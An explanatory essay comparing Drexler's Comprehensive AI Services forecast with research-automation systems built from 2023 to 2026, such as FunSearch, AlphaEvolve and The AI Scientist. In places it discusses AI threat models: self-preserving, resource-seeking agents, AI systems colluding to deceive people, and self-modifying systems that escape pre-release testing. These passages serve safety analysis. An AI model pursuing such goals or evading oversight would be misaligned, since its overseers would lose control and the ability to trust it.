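# How AI research automation developed from 2023 to 2026, compared with the predictions of Comprehensive AI Services

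## What the comprehensive-services model predicted about automated research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do research tasks such as finding better algorithms, running experiments, proving theorems and writing up results. The research may be in biology, mathematics or AI itself. Automating AI research has drawn particular attention because better AI systems could help build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1966 and wrote that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

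Many later writers pictured the loop as running inside a single machine that redesigns itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) instead expected developers to automate research one task at a time, with many systems that each do a particular job. He saw no need for a general machine that improves itself. Once such systems covered nearly every task, they would together amount to general intelligence, a prospect he named Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). The technical report, about 200 pages long, came from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. It grew out of documents that Drexler circulated between late 2016 and late 2018, and it appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model.

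Between 2023 and 2026, companies and universities built many systems that do research, or large parts of it, so we can now compare Drexler's expectations with them. The comparison takes some care because he made firm predictions on some points and left others open.

### Terms

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Examples include translating a document and designing a circuit within a fixed amount of computing time.

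A general model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks. A specialist model does one kind of task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Both kinds run only when other software gives them an input. A model's scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary code around it that supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. An agent is a model in a scaffold that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a given task. An evaluator, such as a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics, is a program or procedure that automatically scores a proposed result.

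An agent in this everyday sense is much more limited than the "AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent" of Drexler's report, by which he means a single general-purpose system that improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

### The single self-improving agent

The best-known account of such a system is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the scenario Drexler takes from this literature, a system that is good at designing AI improves itself until it is far more capable than people, then pursues some goal in the world. Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals would give such a system the same intermediate goals: to survive, keep its final goal unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine built only to play the best possible game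 of chess could turn every resource within reach into chess-playing hardware.

Drexler accepts much of this reasoning but disputes how widely it applies. He draws on another of Bostrom's ideas, the "orthogonality thesis" that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence, and gathering resources for the distant future would only waste effort. Bostrom's dangerous intermediate goals come with final goals of indefinite scope and duration, and Drexler argues that almost no practical task requires a final goal of that kind.

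Deep learning produces opaque networks, and Drexler thought it unwise to count on that changing. He therefore placed control at the boundaries between components, where developers can decide what information each component receives, what it passes on and what task it is trained for. This helps less if many applications draw their competence from a general core, meaning a single opaque general model. One known safety concern about such a core is inner misalignment, in which a trained model pursues goals other than those its training was meant to instil.

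### The argument for automation by pieces

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, presents its argument as a series of short questions. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that people can automate. Automating these tasks leads to technology that helps to improve technology, and then to services of every kind.

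In the longer report, Drexler presents the central step as a deduction. He assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to incrementally automate and speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research not yet automated are human tasks, so he concludes that advances in AI will make it possible to incrementally automate and speed up all of AI research.

The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the opening assumption, which a sceptic who doubts that machines will ever match human insight can reject. The conclusion also leaves open what kind of system does the automating. A single general agent that took over AI research one task at a time would satisfy it just as well as a thousand specialised programs. Drexler needed further arguments to show that separate systems would automate the different tasks.

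Drexler had evidence that the automation of AI research was under way. By 2017 researchers had programs that tuned the settings of neural networks, and they had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to discover better training algorithms and network designs. People still had to define the space in which each program searched, and Drexler expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". Even so, a narrow search program can speed up research as a whole by letting researchers build and test their own ideas faster. Drexler thought that focusing only on full automation, which was relatively distant, distracted people from this nearer effect.

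His argument for separate systems starts from the structure of AI research, which includes devising training algorithms, making benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires universal competence. A self-transforming general agent has no natural place among them. Developers might one day make one, but as a product of research rather than a tool for doing it. Combining all of AI research in a single system wouldn't simplify anything, because the system would need all the same functions as well as tight integration and autonomy.

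### Specialised parts and how they combine

Six predictions about automated research follow from the report, though Drexler never numbered them. The prediction of specialisation is that systems will be competent at particular tasks. Drexler begins by saying that no single service needs every competence, which is hard to dispute. His bolder claim is that training parts in depth and letting many applications draw on them is more promising than training a single undifferentiated system. Researchers at the time had trouble getting a network to carry over what it had learned from one video game to similar games, so he saw little to gain from training one system on tasks as unlike as witty conversation and driving. Children chase balls into the road too rarely for a driving system to learn much about it from traffic, but they chase balls all the time in playgrounds, so a separate model of human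 behaviour would help the car. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics would do better to call on a mathematical system than to discover the mathematics for itself.

Drexler applied the point to medicine, where developing even one therapy draws on many areas of competence and also requires somebody to manage the project and weigh rival proposals. He found it "difficult to envision" a path on which developers would treat all of cancer research as a single task for a generic system.

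Drexler argued that keeping abilities outside a system's task adds to its cost, so developers who optimise for the task and for cost will remove them. He wrote that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, and that competence far from a system's focus, such as theorem proving in a vision system, "will be reliably absent".

The prediction of composition is that, if the parts are specialised, breadth has to come from coordinating them. Drexler compares this to a company, where chemists, engineers and financial managers learn their trades separately and in parallel, and whoever coordinates them needs only a limited share of what each one knows. As evidence that machines develop in the same way, he cites a translation system with a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands.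 These networks start out alike and specialise during training. The design let researchers increase the model's capacity about a thousandfold.

This example supports Drexler's argument less than he wanted. It shows that dividing the labour is useful, but the experts are parts of one network, and their roles emerged from training rather than being assigned by engineers. A single general model can have specialised parts like these and still be a general core.

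Drexler uses tiles to explain how a large collection of services could behave like one capable system. Every possible task is a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. A service covers the tasks it can do, as a tile covers part of a floor. A broader service is a larger tile, and a bare patch is a set of tasks that no service can yet do. General ability means covering the floor, which many small tiles can do as well as a few large ones.

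He meant this partly as a way of thinking and partly as a design. Neural networks already turn images, sentences and products into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, in such a way that similar things get similar vectors. Developers could train a system to assign a vector *q* to each task and a vector *k* to each service, and then measure how well the two match by the cosine of the angle between them:

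cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and, in a space with many dimensions, close to 0 for almost any two random vectors. Each task then goes to a service whose vector is near its own. Drexler did not see scale as an obstacle. A search method of the time could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba was using it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions of items.

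When no existing service covers a task, the task goes to a deeper layer, where a system that has learned how to learn trains a new service for it. Drexler pictures that system as a wide tile with a long delay, because the first use requires data and training. AI research systems are in a still deeper layer. They are wider tiles that require more resources, and they search for new architectures, algorithms and datasets. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the "C" in CAIS, as Drexler put it in the slides, does the work of the "G" in AGI.

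Drexler noted that the picture of task space would hold even if the vector scheme proved unworkable in practice. The picture also doesn't specify how much of the space each AI service covers, so a single service that covered most of it would still fit.

### Limits, products and people

Drexler's prediction of bounded tasks covers running the system as well as what it produces. He holds that consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, monitoring quality and upgrading the software are all limited in scope and duration. He also counts designing an AI system with given hardware in an acceptably short time as a bounded task, along with designing a system that designs AI systems. Because developing services is itself a service, he calls the regress "loopy, not infinite".

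Drexler also expects the systems that develop AI to remain distinct from the products they make. A program that translates documents does not need the machinery that makes translation programs. The developer releases a fixed version, gathers data from all the copies in use, trains a better version centrally, then tests and releases it. In his example of self-driving cars, a maker with *N* cars on the road collects a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time a single car would need. Separation also helps with safety, because testers can examine a product that will not change after they have finished.

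In the comprehensive-services model, people move from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results. Drexler distinguished three kinds of human involvement in research. Participation means acting inside the research loop, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing the results. Monitoring means watching information flows, resource use and the capabilities of finished components, so that somebody can step in. Guidance and monitoring take place outside the loop, so he thought basic AI research could run very fast without giving up either. He expected extensive human involvement to continue in applications that act directly on the world.

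The last of the six predictions is that AI technology improves recursively without any system improving itself. In this loop, researchers use existing tools to make better ones, other groups adopt those, and the progress from each hour of human effort rises "without obvious bound". Drexler points out that the AI research community already works in this loosely coupled way.

### What others expected

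The main opposing argument had already been published. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay Gwern Branwen wrote in 2016 and has since expanded, argued against "tool AI", an idea Holden Karnofsky had put forward in 2011. A tool works out which action would score best and shows it to a person to consider, while an agent works out the action and carries it out. Branwen gave two reasons why people would not stay with tools.

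One reason is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, improving the machine can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. If *h* is one half, the process can run at most twice as fast. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Branwen traces this through "advanced chess", which people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mostly picked among moves the computer suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The human contribution shrank to preparing openings.

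Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A program learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute, when to consult an outside source, and how to set up its own training and design. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool, since it can match the tool by declining to act and do better when acting helps. Branwen notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

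Branwen counts the automated design of neural networks as agency extending to the design of the AI itself, while Drexler counts it as one more service in the research process. Both expect machines to make these design choices, but they disagree about whether a single system will make them all. Drexler also allowed for agents among his services, as long as they were stable and kept to a task, so much of Branwen's case against tools does not apply to Drexler's model.

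Drexler and Branwen disagree more directly about the human role. Drexler can answer the argument from Amdahl's law by keeping people outside the loop, as guides and monitors, but this weakens their control even as it removes the delay. Branwen observes that high-frequency trading firms cannot have many people in their loops, so when something breaks, as it did at Knight Capital, staff may struggle to find the fault before the losses mount. People monitoring research at human speed would have the same problem if the research ran at machine speed.

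Richard Ngo replied directly to CAIS in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several months of conversations with Drexler. Ngo saw a parallel with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, in which Drexler had favoured precise manufacturing over self-replicating machines. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to one large part of the forecast, that services would be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could outdo people at nearly everything. For instance, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most purposes without understanding law as lawyers do.

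But Ngo thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. Many complex tasks do not split cleanly. To write his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would divide that work. He expected a system that learned its own internal divisions to outperform any system whose parts and connections people had to specify or understand, but the parts of such a system would no longer be services with known tasks.

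He also argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, building those faculties once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly, takes less effort than training each service separately. Of the rival predictions from this period, this one bears most directly on whether a research system's competence will be in one general system or spread across specialized services.

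Ngo also doubted that a system of services would stay bounded even if each service did. If a company's chief executive cannot improve on an AI's advice, the company has no more reason to keep the executive, and the remaining system might be given an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The weak point is the service that coordinates the others, which would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the coordinator out of bounded services too, in which case the dispute is again about whether such a system can compete.

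Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, highlighted the forecast's method, which was to extrapolate from how AI progresses now without assuming that a superintelligent agent arrives at some point. Ngo broadly agreed with most of Shah's points. The method keeps speculation close to real engineering, but it also projects the practices of its time into the future. In 2018 researchers normally trained a separate network for each task, and the predictions about specialisation and composition were the most vulnerable to a change in that practice.

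### What would count against the predictions

In the slides, Drexler described the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The prescriptive part makes the model harder to test, because if developers build something else, people may disagree about whether the forecast failed or the developers ignored good advice. Only the forecast is relevant to a comparison with the record.

A second complication is that Drexler defines services by what they do and leaves the implementation open, so a general model that translates documents provides a translation service. He also explicitly allowed for services with broad knowledge, describing his systems as "differentiated (but not necessarily narrow)". A translator, for example, improves with an understanding of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is still to translate text. Even the arrival of an AGI agent would not refute him,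 since he thought people would probably build one "unless actively prevented". He claimed that AI research does not need such an agent and that broad services "will (or readily could)" come before it, but the qualifier "or readily could" makes the second claim nearly impossible to disprove.

The model can still be tested. Drexler thought it safe to assert that complex services would be "neither atomized nor monolithic", and gave reasons to expect separate, focused parts to have the advantage in quality and cost. The table gives a fair test for each of the six predictions.

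| Prediction | Sections of Drexler's report | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation: competence sits in task-specific systems | 12.4, 17.5, 28.3, 38.5 | One general model supplies most of the competence for very different research tasks and matches or beats specialist models |
| Composition: breadth comes from coordinating narrower parts | 38, 39 | Breadth comes from training one model more widely, and coordination adds little |
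| Bounded tasks: result, resources and time have limits | II.7, 19.6 | Systems pursue open-ended goals, or regularly overstep the limits that people set |
| Separation: development systems are distinct from products | I.6 | Systems rewrite themselves while in use, so that developers have no fixed version to test |
| Human role: people describe tasks and judge results | 10.4 | People still do most of the implementation, or they no longer choose the tasks and assess the results |
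| Improvement without a self-improving agent | 10.5 | Progress comes mainly from one system that redesigns itself |

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a scaffold runs twenty copies of one general model and instructs one to plan, another to program and a third to criticise. The copies divide bounded work among themselves, much as Drexler expected, but all their competence comes from one general model, a possibility that Matthew Barnett later took up in a revision of Drexler's model. This matters for safety because Drexler relied on diverse systems to check one another. He argued that AI systems would have difficulty colluding to deceive people if they were numerous and differed in their histories, knowledge and objectives. Twenty copies of one model are numerous, but they share a training history and may have the same faults as a result.

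Drexler's scheme can accommodate a model that helps write its own successor, since it treats a system that builds AI as itself a product of AI research. If the successor is a separate program that people test before release, the technology has improved without any system altering itself. The less people contribute to the design and testing, the harder it becomes to distinguish this process from the self-improvement that Drexler thought unnecessary.

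## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: searching for better programs

The search programs Drexler described could explore only options that people had laid out in advance. A language model that writes code loosens this restriction, because the search can cover any program the model can write. Google DeepMind built such a search, FunSearch, in 2023. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, works on problems from pure mathematics to chip design, and Google now sells access to it.

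### The loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, designed FunSearch for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. Usually the user also fixes most of the program as a skeleton, so that the search changes only the function that makes the crucial decision. The system then repeats these steps:

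1. It draws two programs from a database of those that have worked so far, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both into a prompt, the weaker one first, followed by the heading of a third version with no code under it.
3. A language model writes the missing code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of test inputs. It rejects any program that gives an invalid answer or exceeds its limits on time and memory.
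5. A program that passes goes into the database with its score, and later prompts can draw on it.

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout the search, with no training on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues took about a million samples from Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code.

A search like this can get stuck refining one mediocre idea. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one with the top program from a surviving island. Within an island, programs with identical scores on every test input form a group. The probability of drawing from group *i*, whose overall score is *s*ᵢ, is

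*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

The temperature *T* sets how strongly sampling favours high-scoring programs. It falls as programs accumulate, then resets and falls again, so the search alternates between trying varied programs and concentrating on the best.

### One round on a small problem

One of FunSearch's test problems was bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and each must go immediately into a bin of fixed size, using as few bins as possible. For example, each bin might hold 10 units and the items might measure 6, 5, 3, 4 and 2. The skeleton opens a new bin only when an item fits in none of the open ones, and the function that FunSearch is trying to improve decides which open bin to use.

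The database starts with two standard rules. "First fit" uses the first bin with room, and "best fit" uses the bin that would have the least space left over. Under best fit, the 6 goes into bin A and the 5 into bin B. The 3 then goes into A and the 4 into B, which leaves one unit free in each, so the 2 needs a third bin. First fit gives the same packing. If the score is the negative of the number of bins used, both rules score −3.

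The model receives a prompt containing both rules and a request for another. It might write a rule that picks a bin the item would fill exactly, if there is one, and otherwise picks the bin with the most room. With this rule, the 3 goes into B, the 4 fills A and the 2 fills B. The evaluator returns −2, and the new rule enters the database. With *T* at 1, the formula gives the new rule a 73% chance of being drawn next, against 27% for the two old rules together. With *T* at 0.5, its chance rises to 88%.

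A rule that wins on five items may just be lucky, so a real evaluator averages over many packing problems. Like this rule, the ones FunSearch found use a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a rule on small generated problems and tested it on four standard datasets. On the dataset with the largest problems, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit.

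### The cap-set result

FunSearch became known for a result in pure mathematics about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch produced a short program that generates one with 512. Only four of 140 runs found a cap set of that size.

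A related result, on how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension, depended more on people. Mathematicians measure this growth with a number called the capacity. One of FunSearch's programs raised the proven lower limit on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program, noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions. That search raised the limit to 2.2202, so most of the gain came after the researchers understood the code. The best upper limit is still much higher, at 2.756.

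Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave the language model a modest role, describing it as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. They found that the results did not depend much on which model they used, as long as it had been trained on enough code. Much of FunSearch's ability in 2023 therefore came from the search and the evaluator.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applies FunSearch's loop to larger programs. FunSearch changed a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language. Its prompts can include equations, research papers and the results of earlier attempts. An evaluation can take hours on specialised chips and return several scores. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies most of the proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds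 better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch, and unlike FunSearch it works better with a stronger model.

Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that takes up much of the computing in AI. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. A small reduction matters because the same method works on blocks of a larger matrix. If a method for *n* × *n* matrices uses *R* multiplications, the amount of computation for large *N* × *N* matrices grows roughly as *N* to the power logₙ *R*.

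Finding a recipe means taking a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor, and writing it as a sum of *R* simple terms:

𝒯 = Σᵣ **u**ᵣ ⊗ **v**ᵣ ⊗ **w**ᵣ

Each term requires one multiplication, so an algorithm with fewer terms is faster. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite a program that finds the terms, rather than asking the model for the terms directly. The starting program was an ordinary numerical optimiser, which adjusts the numbers in the terms until the terms add up to the tensor. In one example, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the optimiser, giving it different starting values, random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values.

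AlphaEvolve's programs found a recipe with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. This lowered the exponent from about 2.807 to about 2.792, the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried and beat it on 14. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave an equivalent recipe that needs no complex numbers.

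Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in other parts of mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, where the previous record was 592.

AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule is a few lines of arithmetic based on how much processor time and memory a job needs and how much a machine has free. It recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise go unused. Google's engineers preferred it to a neural network trained for the task because it performed better and they could read, debug and predict it. The results in chip design were more modest at first. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits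 from an arithmetic circuit, but software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

### The specialist it overtook

DeepMind had already built AlphaTensor, a specialized system for matrix multiplication. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for terms into a single-player game. Each move subtracts one term from the tensor and takes away a point, and the game ends when the tensor is zero. The player can usually choose among more than a trillion moves. Fawzi and colleagues designed a neural network for this kind of input and trained it on five million artificial examples and on its own games. Training took a week on 64 cores of Google's AI chips, while 1,600 more processes played the games.

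AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices to 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. For ordinary numbers, it did not get below 49. The network could use only coefficients from a preset list, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and Fawzi and colleagues warned that the list might exclude efficient algorithms. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm relies on complex numbers, which a list of whole numbers excludes.

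AlphaEvolve beat the specialized system on the problem that system was built for, using general models that hadn't been trained for it. It was also quicker to set up, taking hours for most of the other mathematical problems, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). This supports Ngo's argument that building general faculties once takes less effort than training a separate system for each task.

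However, the comparison is not controlled. More than two years separate the two systems, and several people worked on both, so the later team knew the problem well. For some matrix sizes, that team got better results by putting its own ideas into the starting program. Work on specialised search also continued. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used algorithms that AlphaEvolve had found as starting points for a search method built specifically for matrix multiplication.

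AlphaEvolve's solution also involved some specialisation. The general model wrote an optimiser that only decomposes tensors, and this narrow program found the recipe for multiplying matrices. This fits well with Drexler's expectation that broad systems would develop the narrow services that do the work. It fits less well with his expectation that many specialised systems would share the development, since the same Gemini models produced the optimiser, the data-centre rule and the sphere arrangements.

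### Which parts matter

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on the matrix problem, removing parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to find out what each contributes.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| No evolution | The model always sees the original program and never builds on earlier successes |
| No context | The prompt leaves out the added information about the problem |
| Small model only | A single small model makes all the proposals |
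| No full-file evolution | The model can change only one function, the one that measures error |
| No meta-prompts | The model no longer helps to write its own instructions |

Every version did clearly worse than the full system. On the sphere problem, the researchers tested removing only evolution and context, and both removals again hurt the results. The figures, averaged over three runs, show that the search and the stronger models both help, but not how much each contributes, because a part that looks essential in one combination may matter little in another.

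Later work suggests that the strongest model is useful but not indispensable. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a larger study of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, reports that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, and that a mixture sometimes beat the expensive model alone. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

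Researchers also disagree about whether elaborate evolutionary methods outperform simpler ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues that simpler methods perform comparably. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which evolves algorithms for reinforcement learning, did not find that any of five reduced versions of its method performed statistically significantly worse than the full version (*p* = 0.195 to 0.383). However, with only eight paired comparisons for each version, the test had little chance of detecting differences of the size observed.

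*ImprovEvolve* (2026) reports that other researchers set records on several geometric packing problems without a language model, using commercial optimisation software. *ImprovEvolve* matched or beat these records by building basin-hopping into the evolved programs. This classical method repeatedly disturbs a solution and then improves it again. People still had to make small adjustments by hand.

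These systems are mostly evidence against Drexler's prediction of specialisation. A general model proposes solutions in very different fields, and on matrix multiplication it outperformed a network trained for that task. But people write the evaluator and the starting program, which contain much of the knowledge about each problem.

### Who sets the task

From the outside, AlphaEvolve behaves much like a service in Drexler's sense. A client submits a problem and a way of scoring answers, and gets back a program. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the database and the software that builds prompts, while the customer is responsible for the evaluator. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* includes an optional setting that lets customers choose the mixture of models. The product became generally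 available in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

By 2026, AlphaEvolve had a wide range of uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that it improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. It also helped a neural network for planning electricity grids find workable solutions more than 88% of the time, up from 14%. The company chose these examples, so they are better evidence of the system's range than of its success rate. Outside Google, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to improve results on the combinatorics problem of how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern.

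Specifying a problem for these systems can take longer than solving it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months refining their goals and scoring. They often discovered what they wanted only after seeing what the system did with their first attempt. In *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026), the researchers gave a positive score only to correct constructions. They also reported that without their particular set-up, the search tended to settle on programs that worked only for small cases.

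This work of specifying and judging is close to the human role that Drexler described. The tasks are also bounded. For example, Novikov and colleagues gave each evolved search program a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds. None of this required a narrow model, because the limits come from the scaffold and the user's request. They would remain if Google swapped in a more capable Gemini.

### Speeding up Gemini's training

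AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it uses. Training involves large matrix multiplications, which a program called a kernel splits into pieces that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for choosing the size of the pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even a perfect kernel could not have saved much more than 5%.

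The work took days. Novikov and colleagues wrote that it usually takes several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind said in its announcement that it takes weeks. Either way, saving engineers' time may matter more than the 1%, because it lets them try more ideas.

This is recursive improvement in Drexler's sense, because a general model helps improve the training of its successors, which a later version of AlphaEvolve can then use. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and put the length of the feedback loop at months. If each round saved another 1%, which is not guaranteed, training time would halve after about 70 rounds, or about 17 years at one round every three months. According to Google DeepMind, by May 2026 AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in the design of Google's next AI chips, and it had found better rules for managing fast-access memory in two days, a job that had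 previously taken people months.

In this process, people pick the component to improve and decide whether to use the result, so no single system redesigns itself. The result is a separate piece of code that people can test. When AlphaEvolve made the FlashAttention kernel 32% faster for an AI model in large-scale use, automatic tests checked each change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

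Some newer systems blur this separation. *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs* (2026) surveys AlphaEvolve's open-source relatives. It describes ThetaEvolve, which adds reinforcement learning during the search, and Escher-Loop, which moves towards a search system that improves itself. Another system, TTT-Discover, adjusts the model's weights to the problem it is solving. Because the model or the search procedure changes during use in these systems, developers can no longer follow Drexler's recommendation to test a fixed version beforehand.

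### Where no evaluator exists

All of these searches depend on an automatic score. FunSearch worked best when the evaluator was fast and gave partial credit, so that slightly better programs scored higher than slightly worse ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside its scope because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof. AlphaEvolve can use evaluations that take hours, but Novikov and colleagues still exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, which rules out much of biology and chemistry. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but its developers did not optimise it to work from such grades.

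The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) finds the same pattern across automated research. Systems can credibly work with more autonomy where a computer can run the work and quickly check the results, and with less where the evidence is slow to gather, mixed or physical.

Researchers can also let agents decide what counts as progress instead of giving them a score. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a field or topic and access to papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that checking the rest would take months.

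## The AI Scientist: from research idea to written paper

AlphaEvolve depends on an automatic score, and no program can reliably score a research paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI, working with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia, used a language model to score papers instead. Their system, The AI Scientist, takes a topic in machine learning, runs experiments on it, writes a complete paper and reviews it. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which started from code that people had written. The second version, from 2025, writes its own code. A paper in *Nature* in March 2026 covers both.

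### What people fix and what the model decides

The two versions go through much the same stages, and general models do the work in all of them.

| Stage | What people fix | What the general model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The topic and instructions; in 2024 also a working program and one or two sample ideas | The hypothesis, the planned experiments, and scores for its own idea's interest, novelty and feasibility |
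| Literature check | The database of papers and the number of searches | What to search for and whether the idea is new |
| Code | In 2024 the starting program; in 2025 only coding rules and some suggested datasets | In 2024 the changes to the program; in 2025 the whole program |
| Experiments | Limits on their number and running time | What to try next and which result is best |
| Figures | In 2024 a basic plotting script; in 2025 general guidelines | What to plot; in 2025 also whether a figure is clear enough |
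| Manuscript | A blank conference template, advice on each section and a page limit | The text and the citations |
| Review | A conference's review form and guidelines | The scores and a decision to accept or reject |

In the 2024 version, a run might start from a program that trains a small language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. The AI Scientist's own language model proposes about 50 ideas for changing the program and searches the literature for each one. Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on the same model, then edits the program. It runs up to five experiments per idea, makes up to four attempts to fix each one that fails, and takes notes after every experiment. The AI Scientist's model writes the paper from these notes, section by section, under instructions to use only real results and real citations.

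Lu and colleagues designed the system so that reviews of finished papers could guide the next ideas. In practice they generated all the ideas first, which let them run the experiments in parallel. The runs they reported therefore did not test whether the system could build on its own findings.

### Tree search without templates

The 2024 version needed people to write a new program for every topic, and it ran experiments in a single sequence, each building on the one before. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed both restrictions by having the system search a tree of attempts.

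Each node of the tree is one attempt, with its own plan, program, results and figures. The model writes the program and the computer runs it. If the program crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and saves the error message. If it runs, a model that can read images checks the figures, and the system also marks the node as buggy if it finds a problem such as a missing legend or a misleading graph. The system then continues from several nodes at once, repairing buggy ones and improving the working ones that a language model judges most promising.

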